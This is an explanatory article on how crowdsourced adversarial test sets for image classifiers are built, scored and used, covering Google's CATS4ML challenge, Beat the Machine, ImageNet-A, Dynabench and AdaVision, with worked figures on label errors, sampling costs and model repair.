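# Crowdsourced adversarial test sets for image classifiers: how they are built, checked and used

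## What is a crowdsourced adversarial test set, and why build one?

An image classifier is a program that labels what a photograph shows, using words such as "bird", "canoe" or "muffin". Developers test it on a collection of images that people have already labelled, called a test set, and count how often the program's labels match the people's. An adversarial test set consists of images that somebody chose or made because classifiers get them wrong. In a crowdsourced one, outside contributors send in the images, and separate raters judge whether each proposed label fits. Google ran one such project in 2021 under the name CATS4ML, short for Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning.

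People build crowdsourced adversarial test sets because ordinary test sets tend to be easy. In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, the post that announced the Google challenge, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) complained that many ordinary test sets contain photos whose subject anyone can identify at a glance. A classifier can do well on such photos and still fail on whole kinds of pictures missing from the test set.

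Everyday use often doesn't expose those failures either. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) distinguishes errors that come to light by themselves from errors that don't. A bank learns about a fraud its software missed when the customer complains, but nobody reports a canoe photo that a search failed to return.

### Scores, labels and accuracy

A classifier gives each label it covers a score, usually between 0 and 1, which users read as its confidence that the label applies. There are two common ways to turn these scores into answers. One is to take the top choice, the label with the highest score, as the only answer. The other is to set a threshold, say 0.5, and count every label above it as present, so a picture may end up with ten labels or none.

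ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes and one official label per image, is the standard case of the first kind. Its usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-scoring label matches the official one. Developers have to hold out the test images, meaning they don't use them in training, because otherwise a high score might reflect memory of those images. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

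Top-1 accuracy assumes that each photograph has one correct label, but photographs rarely contain only one thing. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use for testing, they found that 33.3% showed objects from several classes, 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, and about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photo with the official label "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and four other listed objects. A classifier whose top choice is "desk" loses a point for a correct answer. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) cites an earlier relabelling in which many top-1 errors turned out to be valid labels that nobody had recorded. So when a classifier's answer doesn't match the test label, the error may be in either one, and somebody has to check which.

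Open Images, the collection that CATS4ML drew on, follows the second approach. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes about 9.2 million Flickr photos and 19,794 possible labels. Nobody can remember that many labels or check each photo against all of them, so a classifier suggests labels and people verify them. When the checkers are untrained internet users, seven of them vote and the majority decides. The dataset marks each label as present, absent or unknown for each photo.

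For the validation and test photos, about 167,000 in all, only labels that scored above 0.5 became candidates for human checking. If a photo contained a canoe but the classifier scored "canoe" at 0.1, the label never went to a person by this route, and the canoe stayed unknown.

When an image can have many labels, the natural unit of testing is the image-label pair, which is one image and one proposed label that may or may not fit it. A classifier can fail on a pair by reporting an object that isn't there (a false positive, or false alarm) or by failing to report one that is (a false negative, or miss). The same photo can produce both kinds of failure under two different labels.

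### Altered images and unaltered ones

In this field, "adversarial" first described a different kind of image. An attacker takes an image x that a classifier labels correctly and uses an algorithm to compute a small change δ, so that x + δ gets a wrong label. The algorithm keeps the size of δ, usually measured by an ℓp norm, within a limit ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, for example, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The changed image looks the same to a person. Aroyo and Paritosh reproduce an example in which adding a faint layer of computed noise to a picture of a panda changes the classifier's answer to "gibbon".

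A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that people label reliably and a classifier labels wrongly. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered 7,500 of them into a test set called ImageNet-A. They estimate that the graduate students who worked on it could label about 90% of the pictures correctly. In one sequence of an alligator swimming, the classifier's labels changed from frame to frame and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". One proposed explanation, from *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024), is that such photos contain a texture the model strongly associates with another class.

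Adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to small computed changes to an image, did not help with the unaltered photos in ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained this way, and its accuracy was 1.68%, against 2.17% for an ordinary network of the same type. Both networks belong to an older generation of models, and a gap of half a point means little in itself. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite earlier work in which most computed perturbations worked only against models from the same family as the one they were made for, whereas the ImageNet-A photos caused errors in every family they tried.

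Some researchers prefer not to call natural images adversarial, even when a classifier gets them wrong. *MagNet* (2017), a paper on defences against perturbed images, limits the term to artificial inputs, partly because finding natural errors by brute force would require people to collect and label all the natural images first, which is slow and laborious. Crowdsourcing is one way to get that work done. Perturbations matter most to someone who expects an attacker, but unaltered photos are more useful for learning how a classifier will fail in ordinary use.

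### Errors that the scores do not reveal

A classifier's errors are easy to find when its confidence is low, but it can also be wrong with high confidence, meaning a score far from the borderline. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls the low-confidence errors known unknowns and the high-confidence errors unknown unknowns. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) notes that earlier studies of two-class problems typically set the threshold between the two at a confidence of 0.65, and calls such thresholds arbitrary.

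Lakkaraju and colleagues explain the second kind with cats and dogs. If every dog in the training photos is black and every cat is white or brown, colour alone separates the two classes, so a model may rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. Such a model labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence, because no training photo contradicted the colour rule. Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, give a starker example, in which a model with only three classes (zebra, bird and train) labelled an airplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

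Active learning, the usual way to economize on human labelling, doesn't help find errors a model makes confidently. Developers pick out the images on which the model's scores are least certain and pay people to label those. If a model gives four photos scores of 0.52, 0.45, 0.999 and 0.02 for "bird", uncertainty sampling, the simplest form of active learning, sends the first two to a person. If the third is an airplane and the fourth is a bird in an odd pose, no one checks either error. The more confident the error, the later its image comes in the queue. Attenberg and colleagues object that these strategies select images from exactly where someone hunting for unknown unknowns doesn't want to look.

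Calibrating the model's confidence scores would help, but it wouldn't identify which confident answers are wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a million photos a confidence of 0.999, about a thousand of those answers are still wrong. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors caused by a bias in the training data cluster together, as the white dogs do, and they cite Attenberg and colleagues for evidence that this happens in practice. A model could therefore be right 99.9% of the time at that confidence level and still be wrong about nearly every white dog.

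### What random sampling costs

The obvious alternative is to ignore the scores, draw images at random and have people check them all. This is unbiased and works for common objects, but for rare ones the number of images to check quickly becomes impractical.

Suppose the object of interest appears in 0.1% of images, and the classifier errs on 5% of the images that contain it and on 5% of those that don't. A missed object then turns up in 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 of all images, or one in 20,000. A random sample of that size would look like this on average:

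| | Classifier reports the object | Classifier does not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Object absent | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |

People have to inspect about 20,000 images to find one miss, and they come across about 1,000 false alarms along the way. These figures are adapted from an example in *Beat the Machine* about web pages with hate speech. The paper gives the classifier's error rate as 95%, but this is a misprint, because the totals only work out if 95% is its accuracy.

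Checking only the images where the classifier did not report the object barely reduces the work, since 18,982 remain. Collecting several votes per image multiplies it. Kuznetsova and colleagues used seven votes per image for their untrained checkers, and at that rate finding one miss takes 140,000 judgements. That figure covers misses of any kind, but if only one in ten has a confident score, finding one unknown unknown takes 200,000 images.

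Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The classifier in the table is right on 95% of the sample, but a program that never reported the object would be right on 99.9%.

### Propose, run, confirm

Crowdsourced adversarial test sets avoid the cost by having people guess where a model's errors are. Every such project has three steps, though not always in the same order: someone proposes an image with a label that may or may not fit it, a model is run on the image, and people other than the proposer check the label. If the model's errors decide what enters the set, it is called the target model. In CATS4ML, contributors earned points when raters' votes on an image-label pair disagreed with the average score of several models.

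Without contributors' proposals, the project would just be checking images in bulk. Contributors add hunches about blind spots. Somebody who suspects that a classifier relies on colour can look specifically for white dogs, which no ranking by uncertainty would bring up. Hard images can also be found without such hunches. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photos in bulk from sites whose users had already labelled them, then used adversarial filtering, which removes every image that a target model classifies correctly. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photos. The filter left 8,925, a further pass for variety left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those by hand. This method saves labelling work because the photos already have labels, but it is much less useful for objects that nobody has tagged.

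Without testing against a model, the set is only a collection of pictures that people believe to be hard, and they are often wrong. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, ran six models on the pairs that CATS4ML contributors had submitted as likely errors. Of the 6,564 pairs on which raters reached a clear verdict, 1,784 (27.2%) caused no error in any of the six models.

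The confirmation step is needed even though contributors supply labels, because they have an incentive to claim errors that aren't real. When Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find web pages that a classifier had misclassified, some submitted random addresses and claimed each time that the classifier was wrong, so trusted judges had to decide. Honest contributors' labels need checking too. Parrish and colleagues found no clear human verdict for 4,104 (38.5%) of the 10,668 distinct image-label pairs in CATS4ML. A model that disagrees with the contributor on one of those pairs hasn't clearly made an error.

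Selecting images on which a model and a label disagree also selects for wrong labels. Suppose contributors propose 1,000 images, 50 of them mislabelled, and the target model is right about 90% of the time on the other 950. It gets about 95 of those wrong, and they go into the test set. Nearly all of the 50 mislabelled images go in too, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong label. The share of wrong labels therefore rises from 5% in the pool to about a third in the test set, and it would be higher still with a better model. Volkov and colleagues describe something similar from an earlier case study of their own, in which trained annotators reviewed difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them and accepted the model's answer in about half the cases.

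## How are contributors led to images that a classifier gets wrong?

Contributors looking for a classifier's mistakes need to know what kind of mistake to look for, where to search, whether an attempt has worked and how successes are rewarded. A project's organizers decide all of this, and their decisions largely determine which errors contributors find. Many later designs build on Beat the Machine, which Attenberg and colleagues created in 2011 to test classifiers of web pages. It didn't involve images, but its designers described the failed versions as well as the one they kept, and most of the faults could occur with any kind of content.

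### Four versions of Beat the Machine

The classifiers were meant to keep advertisements off pages with hate speech or adult content. At first the group asked workers to find example pages on a given topic. Ipeirotis (2011) recalls in the slides of a talk, *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, that submissions soon resembled the pages already collected, because nothing rewarded workers for finding anything new. Classifiers trained on those pages did very well on held-out parts of the same collection but failed on kinds of page that nobody had submitted.

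Beat the Machine paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit addresses of web pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error. Trusted judges, recruited separately, then labelled the pages. Their verdicts took between a few minutes and a few hours, and until then workers couldn't tell whether their approach was working.

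So the designers ran the classifier on each address immediately and showed the worker its answer. A worker who thought the answer was wrong could submit the page for provisional points, which were converted to money once the judges agreed. The judges were as slow as before, but workers could now drop a page that the classifier had obviously got right.

With faster feedback, workers looked for the errors that were easiest to find. Hate speech is rare, so finding a harmless page that the classifier has flagged takes much less effort than finding a hateful page that it has missed. The designers wanted missed hateful pages but received mostly false alarms. Some workers also cheated by submitting random web addresses and disputing every answer.

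The third version split the work into two tasks. In one, workers looked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it flagged. Workers found this easier to understand, and it removed one way of cheating. Under the earlier rules, a worker could submit a page that the classifier clearly labeled as hate speech, call it harmless and hope that the judge would agree. In the new task for missed hate speech, the system could reject such a page without sending it to a judge, because the classifier hadn't missed it.

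The last change made the bonus grow with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, reaching 50 cents when that confidence was close to 100%. A flat payment had rewarded borderline errors as much as confident ones, which were the errors the exercise was meant to find. Workers also earned a small amount for pages on which the classifier was right but unsure, such as a hate speech page with a score of 60%. CATS4ML similarly based its points on the gap between the raters' votes and the models' average score.

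Paying by confidence doesn't stop people from submitting the same kind of error repeatedly. Ipeirotis reports that once workers found a weakness, they kept probing it; his example is pornography in several languages. He proposed paying most for confident errors of an unfamiliar kind, less for confident errors in known weak areas, and least for cases where the classifier was already uncertain. He also wanted to pay more for kinds of error that are common on the web, since otherwise a rare error would earn as much as one that affects thousands of pages.

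Feedback on the workers themselves is harder to get right. When Ipeirotis showed page labellers their quality scores, some were furious, and one who scored 92% wanted to know what was keeping them from 100%. He had more success giving slow-loading pages and fake error messages to people who answered badly. Most spammers gave up, and 15% of them began to do good work, but the method had no effect on automated programs.

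### What the web-page contributors found

Attenberg and colleagues compared the final version with stratified sampling, the usual way of checking a classifier's output. They divided the range of confidence scores into equal intervals and drew the same number of pages from each, which yields more uncertain pages than a random draw would. For adult content, people found errors in 16% of the sampled pages and in over 25% of the pages that workers submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%.

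These percentages count errors per page judged and leave out the time workers spent searching, so they show that the judges' time was better used, but the total labour per error could still have been higher. The confidence of the errors is stronger evidence for the method. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had rated an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the sampled errors were borderline cases. Sampling more of the uncertain pages would have raised the 16% and the 9%, but only by adding errors that could already be suspected from the scores.

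Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors formed patterns or were unrelated oddities. They trained a new model to tell misses from false alarms among the workers' finds, then tested it on held-out finds. It did well, and better than a model trained the same way on the sampled pages. Models trained on one collection were of little use on the other. The group concluded that workers had found whole areas that the classifier misjudged.

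I would read that result, if it stood alone, more cautiously.

Workers who keep exploiting the same weakness will submit similar pages, and people searching for misses probably used different search terms from people searching for false alarms. Either habit would make the pages they found easy for a model to sort. The errors were clearly not random, but the test doesn't show how common such pages are or how many of the classifier's weaknesses the workers never found.

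### Telling contributors how the model decides

Workers in Beat the Machine had to guess from the classifier's outputs how it made decisions. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) gave workers a hint, a simple rule that approximates the model's confident decisions. For film reviews, the rule might be that the model labels a review positive if it contains "best" but not "bad".

The worker receives a review that fits the rule and that the model has confidently classified as positive. If the review is negative, the worker reports an error. If it is positive, the worker tries to make it negative while keeping it within the rule, perhaps by adding that the best part was the end credits. A worker who can't do this rejects the task.

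The rules come from a decision tree, which sorts texts by whether they contain particular words. A "multi-armed bandit" algorithm then picks the next rule to show. It chooses rules that have already led to errors more often, but still tries others.

Vandenhof and Law gave each confident error a value of 1 and subtracted the cost of the worker's action. By this measure, their method beat the algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which selects suspicious cases from a fixed pool, by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews and 68.5% on text messages. Picking rules at random worked about as well as their way of choosing them. Showing workers a rule helped a great deal on food reviews and text messages, but not on film reviews, where the rules had a precision of only 60.7%. A poor description of the model therefore seems to be about as useful as none. The experimenters had removed part of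 the training data to make sure there were blind spots to find.

This approach is hard to apply to photographs, because pictures are harder to edit than sentences and pixels don't come with a ready list of features like "contains the word 'best'". *What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) also exposed the model's reasoning, but had people describe images instead of changing them. Its target models classified indoor scenes. For each selected photo, software highlighted the areas that had most influenced the model, and some workers named the objects in those areas. Other workers marked the objects that a person would need to see to recognize the room. In one case, the model classified a kitchen as a conference room. The highlighted objects were a chair and the ceiling, while people marked the microwave, oven, counter and sink.

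The software then searched for confident predictions on similar images, which were likely to be wrong for the same reason. With 300 described images from each of two collections, the method scored 31% higher than the algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues on F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are real errors with the share of real errors that are flagged. But the experimenters had planted many of those errors, for example by keeping ovens out of the training photos of kitchens. Faults that arise by themselves may be messier than planted ones, which have one simple cause that a worker can name.

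### Live answers from the model

Dynabench, an open-source platform for creating datasets and testing models, is built around instant feedback, which Beat the Machine added in its second version. A person writes an example, one or more target models respond immediately, and the person can try again. *Dynabench* (2021) presents the platform mainly as a tool for collecting text.

Results from text projects suggest that errors become harder to find when the target model is updated during collection. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports an experiment with 20 rounds of 550 sentences each. Workers succeeded at a fairly constant rate against a model that never changed, but their success rate fell against one that the researchers updated as the data came in. *Dynabench* cites an earlier project in which fewer than one in ten attempts produced a verified error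 in the later rounds, and another in which each valid example took longer to write when the model was stronger. Contributors who are paid per success can therefore be expected to earn less as the target model improves.

The reward can also be a prize. In a contest on Dynabench, described in *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022), each team submitted 100 questions about short passages, and the team with the highest share of questions validated as model errors won. This rule discourages careless claims, but unlike the final bonus in Beat the Machine, it rewards a narrow error as much as a confident one.

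*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) extended the live-model approach to photographs. Workers typed questions about a picture, and the model that had won a 2020 visual question answering contest answered them. They continued until they fooled the model or had tried ten questions, but could skip to another picture after three failures. They could use a magnifier to ask about small details. According to *Dynatask* (2022), Facebook AI and Tecnológico de Monterrey ran the project on Dynabench, whose leaderboard for the task also includes an adversarial set from Microsoft and Tsinghua.

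Here the organizers supply the photograph and the worker only has to think of a question. This removes the search for images, which is the hardest part of testing a classifier, but it also means that a model may fail because someone asked about a tiny detail, even when the photo is ordinary. Workers could also skip pictures that gave them no ideas, so the pictures that remain were selected partly for being easy to ask about.

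### Searching five billion images

A person who suspects that a classifier misses stop signs in snow needs photos of snowy stop signs to test this. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that searches for such photos in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images with accompanying text. AdaVision uses CLIP, a model that turns texts and images into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a description's vector lies close to those of the pictures it fits.

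The user types a topic, such as "stop sign". AdaVision retrieves the images closest to it and runs the target model on them, and the user marks some of the answers as right, wrong or off-topic. The next search then starts from the failures as well as from the words. The tool draws up to three of the marked images, with probabilities proportional to 1 − ys, where s is the model's confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A confident error thus gets a weight close to 2 and a confident right answer a weight close to 0. The tool mixes the vectors of these images into one vector q_i and combines it with the vector of the typed topic, q_t:

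q = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] q_i + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] q_t

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When λ is near 0, the search returns images that look like the failures, and when it is near 1, images that match the typed words. If a stop sign in snow has fooled the model, the search will soon return more of them. After every round, a small classifier is retrained on the user's marks and moves likely failures to the top of the list. Users who run out of ideas can get new topics from the language model GPT-3, such as unexpected places to see the object.

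Gao and colleagues tested the tool with 40 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or a related subject. Sixteen looked for errors that the image classifier ViT-H/14 made on bananas and brooms, two classes on which it had 90% top-1 accuracy. Another 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a program that writes captions. Everyone did two rounds in random order, each lasting 15 to 20 minutes and covering different categories. They used the full tool in one round and only a text search that showed the model's answers in the other.

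A classifier's answer counted as wrong only if it named something that wasn't in the picture, so "desk" would have passed for a photo of a mouse on a desk. Users found close to twice as many failures with the full tool as with the plain search. A topic counted as a bug once it had produced ten failures, or eight for the object detector. Of the 40 users, 28 found at least one bug with the full tool, compared with 16 without it. Twelve found two or more with the full tool, compared with one without it. Users found that ViT-H/14 associated kitchen counters with microwaves and witch hats with cauldrons, and that the detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

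A topic might still describe nothing more than a handful of unlucky photos. To check, Gao and colleagues took 30 topics about six kinds of object, retrieved new images for each and labelled the first 50 that fitted the description. They did the same with topics from Domino, a program that groups a classifier's errors on an existing test set and captions each group automatically. These were the average failure rates:

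| Source of the topics | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision users | 28.47% | 56.93% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| Plain "a photo of" the object | 1.33% | 15.7% |

The users had searched only for errors in ViT-H/14, but ResNet-50, an older and weaker network, failed even more often on their topics. The comparison favours AdaVision a little, because it uses the five topics per object with the most failures and because an author ran the sessions for two of the six objects, but the gap is too wide for these choices to explain much of it. With a failure rate of 28%, ViT-H/14 still classified most images of its supposed weak spots correctly.

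CLIP limits what users can find. Gao and colleagues expect it to do worse on medical or satellite images and on complicated descriptions. A search with the right description is also unlikely to return a photo that CLIP gets wrong, so users will probably miss some failures that the target model shares with CLIP.

### Does asking people for failures scale?

Han and colleagues argued in 2021 that it is unrealistic to expect crowd workers to produce pictures that a classifier gets wrong, and that even searching the web for them is too difficult to yield large numbers. They proposed that people describe images from an existing pool and that an algorithm pick out the classifier's likely errors.

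For every image on which the model is at least 65% confident, the algorithm lists the 100 most similar images according to the model's features and the 100 most similar according to the nouns in people's descriptions. If the model misclassifies an airplane as a bird, the first list will contain birds and the second airplanes. The algorithm rates an image as more suspicious the less its two lists overlap. In each round, it moves the 100 most suspicious images into the training data, and the researchers retrain the model.

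Han and colleagues ran the experiment without a live crowd, using captions from COCO, a public photo collection for which five Mechanical Turk workers had already described each image. Those workers wrote without any classifier in mind. Because the captions were free, the experiment doesn't show the method's main cost. Each round tested about 1,000 images, so a live crowd would have had to write some 5,000 captions for the algorithm to choose 100 images.

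The researchers had trained the model on birds, zebras and trains, and left out airplanes, giraffes and clocks. Of the first 100 images the method selected, only 55 showed one of the missing objects. These objects appeared in 51% of the test images, so a random draw would have contained nearly as many, though the model would not have been confidently wrong about all of them. Over several rounds, however, the method found more confident errors than the algorithms it was compared with, including that of Lakkaraju and colleagues.

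AdaVision's results count against the strong form of the objection, since people with a good search tool found groups of failures within minutes. Han and colleagues also expected people to struggle to define patterns of error in complex images, but AdaVision's topics are such patterns. However, AdaVision's users had graduate training and received a $25 gift card for an hour's session, and 12 of the 40 found no bug even with the full tool. CATS4ML is better evidence on quantity, with 10,668 distinct image-label pairs from its contributors. Both projects used an existing collection of images, as Han and colleagues recommended, but let people choose from it themselves. Their objection seems right about unaided searches but too pessimistic about searches with a suitable tool.

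### Repairing the classifier

Ipeirotis reports that his group couldn't add the errors found through Beat the Machine to the classifier's training data without making the classifier worse. Attenberg and colleagues compare the danger to feeding a linear regression too many outliers, which pull the line away from the ordinary points. The group could train a separate model to recognize the errors, which was useful for warning where the classifier was likely to be wrong.

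Han and colleagues had an easier fault to fix because their model lacked three of the six classes. When they added only images of the missing classes, its accuracy rose from 46% to 83% by the fifth round. The model also became less confident in its remaining errors on those classes, so ordinary uncertainty sampling could find them. But this made the model worse on the other three classes. By the ninth round it got about 11% of the birds, zebras and trains wrong, up from about 6% at the start.

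Gao and colleagues trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 images, 20 from each of their 30 topics. For comparison, they trained another copy on 600 ordinary images of the same six objects. They also tested topics that a careless repair might damage. The model had often called lemons next to tea "consomme", for instance, so they checked that it could still recognize consomme. The table gives accuracy in percent:

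| Test images | Before | After 600 ordinary images | After 600 AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the repaired topics | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| The same topics, from Google Images | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Topics that the repair might damage | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Five other test sets, the six objects | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Five other test sets, all classes | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.2 |

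The repair worked and did no visible harm elsewhere. But ordinary images alone account for 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on the repaired topics, and for 4.1 of the 6 points gained on the same objects in the other test sets, including ImageNet-A. The images users found added the rest. Accuracy over all classes hardly changed, which fits a criticism cited in *Models in the Loop* (2021) that training on adversarially collected text doesn't necessarily improve results on ordinary test sets.

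Gao and colleagues tried only six labels and one round of repair, and they warn that smaller models may forget more of what they had learned. Repairing the object detector or the captioning program would take more work, because users had only marked the output as right or wrong. Somebody would have to draw the missing boxes or write the correct captions before anyone could train on the failures.

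## How did Google's CATS4ML challenge collect its images?

Google ran CATS4ML as a public competition in early 2021. Anyone who registered could search a fixed pool of photographs for ones that classifiers mislabel, and a leaderboard ranked contributors by points. Aroyo and Paritosh wanted unmanipulated photos that people can interpret reliably but many models get confidently wrong. They presented the challenge as a complement to Dynabench. Instead of writing new examples, contributors looked for errors in a dataset that researchers were already using.

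### The pool of photographs

Kuznetsova and colleagues, who built Open Images, started from every Flickr photo licensed for reuse as of November 2015. They didn't search for particular objects, so the collection contains whatever people happened to photograph. They then removed near-duplicates and any photo that also appeared elsewhere on the internet. This took out many of the simple pictures that image searches return and left a high proportion of busy scenes.

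Most of the labels on these photos are unchecked classifier output. For the 9.0 million training photos in version 4, the Open Images website lists 79.0 million machine-generated labels, almost nine per photo, and 27.9 million human-verified labels, about three per photo. More than half of the verified labels record that something is absent. According to the website, the machine-generated labels have a "substantial false positive rate". Human checking removed nearly all false positives from the verified labels.

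Google had already looked for confident errors in the training photos, but only by sampling. Kuznetsova and colleagues ran dozens of classifiers and had people check a stratified sample of each classifier's predictions for a class. They divided the predictions by logit, which for a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), into intervals two units wide, so the boundaries above 0.5 fell at scores of about 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. For a common class such as "bird", such a sample leaves a great many high-scoring photos unchecked.

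Because the pool was fixed, contributors couldn't upload trick pictures, and everyone searched the same material. But they also couldn't find failures that the pool didn't contain, such as those involving objects or fashions from after 2015. According to *CATS4ML*, the organizers' slides explaining the challenge to prospective contributors, they had selected 1.3 million photos for the pool, about one in seven of the full collection.

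### The target labels

The organizers also limited the search to a short list of labels to keep it manageable. Parrish and colleagues list 23 labels: eight objects, three events, nine roles or professions and three abstract concepts. Examples include "muffin", "canoe", "funeral", "bus driver" and "smile".

The organizers avoided controversial and sensitive topics and chose labels with different degrees of ambiguity. For example, "child" is a broad concept, "athlete" can mean different things in different cultures, and a photo may not show whether someone in a white coat is a physician or a nurse.

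That choice conflicts with the aim of finding photos that people interpret reliably. A picture of an adult shouting beside a sports field may show a coach, a parent or a teacher, and viewers can't tell which from the picture alone. Raters later reached no clear verdict on 187 of the 215 pairs submitted for "coach". Such pairs are useful mainly for studying disagreement between people.

### What a contributor did

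A contributor created an account, downloaded the lists of photos and target labels, and began to search. The slides recommended using Open Images' web viewer with its display options switched off to make the photos easier to see. A search for "muffin" returned photos that the dataset associates with muffins, and the slides highlighted four that might not show a muffin.

The contributor then listed the chosen photos and labels in a file and uploaded it. A quota limited submissions, and scores appeared when the leaderboard was next updated. People could work alone or in teams and keep submitting until 30 April 2021.

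Unlike Dynabench or AdaVision, this procedure did not immediately show contributors how the target models answered. Their main clue was the viewer's search results. If a search for "muffin" returned a photo without a muffin, either a classifier or a person who checked its answer had probably made a mistake.

Searching under the target label works better for finding false alarms than for finding misses. If the dataset doesn't label a canoe in a photo, a search for canoes won't return that photo, so a contributor has to search for something else, perhaps lakes or fishing. The raters' verdicts suggest that contributors looked for both kinds of error. A pair of photo and label can expose only a miss if the label fits, and only a false alarm if it doesn't. Among pairs with a clear verdict, raters judged that the label fitted in 721 of 774 for "smile" but only 19 of 447 for "muffin". Contributors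 seem to have looked mainly for smiles that the models had missed and for other food that the models had mistaken for muffins.

### How a pair earned points

The slides illustrate the scoring rule, under which the raters' votes had to contradict the models' average score, with two examples, one about muffins and one about a bagel that a machine takes for a doughnut:

| Proposed label | Raters | Machine | Outcome |
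|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, first photo | No | Yes | False positive, earns points |
| Muffin, second photo | Yes | Yes | No error, earns nothing |
| Doughnut | No | Yes | False positive, earns points |
| Bagel | Yes | No | False negative, earns points |

The second muffin photo earns no points, however odd it looks, because the machine's answer is correct. The bagel photo earns points under both labels because the challenge scored each photo-label pair separately. The example is only an illustration, since neither "doughnut" nor "bagel" is among the 23 target labels.

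Averaging the models' scores favours errors that several models share, so a contributor couldn't do well by finding the quirks of a single model. Suppose six models score a photo of a cupcake for "muffin", the raters say no, and an average above 0.5 counts as a yes. With scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.63, so the image-label pair earns points even though two models were right. If one model gives 0.95 and the other five give 0.1, the average is 0.24, and the pair earns nothing even though one model was badly wrong.

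However, an average doesn't show how confident the individual models were. If all six gave the cupcake a score of 0.55, the machine's answer would also be yes, even though every model was nearly undecided. If the models are similar, their average is also weak evidence about classifiers in general. The six that Parrish and colleagues later ran on the submissions were all unpublished Google variants of one design, Inception V2, and some had helped to label Open Images.

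Neither the announcement nor the slides mention an extra reward for finding a new kind of error. Ipeirotis had proposed such a reward ten years earlier to stop people from repeating themselves.

### What ten people found

Although Google had invited researchers and developers worldwide, only ten people submitted anything. They sent in more than 14,000 pairs. Parrish and colleagues counted 13,683 as valid, meaning that the photo came from Open Images and the label was on the list. Of these, 3,015 were duplicates, leaving 10,668 distinct pairs. Contributors chose their own labels and decided how many photos to submit for each, with very uneven results:

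| Labels | Pairs per label | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2,781 | 26.1% |
| Smile, lipstick, canoe, chopsticks, athlete, muffin, child | 504 to 1,035 | 52.4% |
| Chef, firefighter, coach, construction worker, American football, pizza, selfie, funeral, croissant | 137 to 384 | 17.6% |
| Bus driver, Thanksgiving, physician, teacher, graduation, nurse | 45 to 100 | 3.9% |

Parrish and colleagues suggest that birds dominate because Open Images has many of them, they are easy to spot while browsing, and people know many ways a bird can be depicted. None of these reasons concerns how often classifiers fail on birds, so the table shows where contributors looked and does not rank the classifiers' weaknesses.

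The imbalance also affects any single score computed over the whole set. If a new model improves by 10 percentage points on the bird pairs and on nothing else, its overall accuracy rises by 2.6 points. If it improves by 10 points on only the nurse pairs, its overall accuracy rises by 0.04 points. Averaging the accuracies of the 23 labels would weight them equally, but accuracy on the small groups is imprecise. Raters reached a clear verdict on only 22 of the 45 nurse pairs. If a model gets half of those right, the 95% margin of error is about 21 points in either direction, and that assumes the 22 photos are a random sample, which they are not.

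The small number of contributors seems to me a more serious limitation than the imbalance. Ten people produced an average of more than 1,000 distinct pairs each, and one person's thousand pairs may come from only a handful of ideas about what confuses a classifier, so the set probably contains far fewer independent ideas than its size suggests. The contributors also chose to take part, and an open call to people who work on machine learning is unlikely to attract many bus drivers or nurses, who might have known which pictures of their work look misleading.

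In principle, the duplicates could be used to estimate how many errors were left to find, with the same method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two people search the same pool independently, each finds 100 errors, and 50 of these are the same. Then each has found about half of the errors in the pool, and the total is roughly 100 × 100 / 50 = 200. If they have only five in common, the estimate rises to 2,000.

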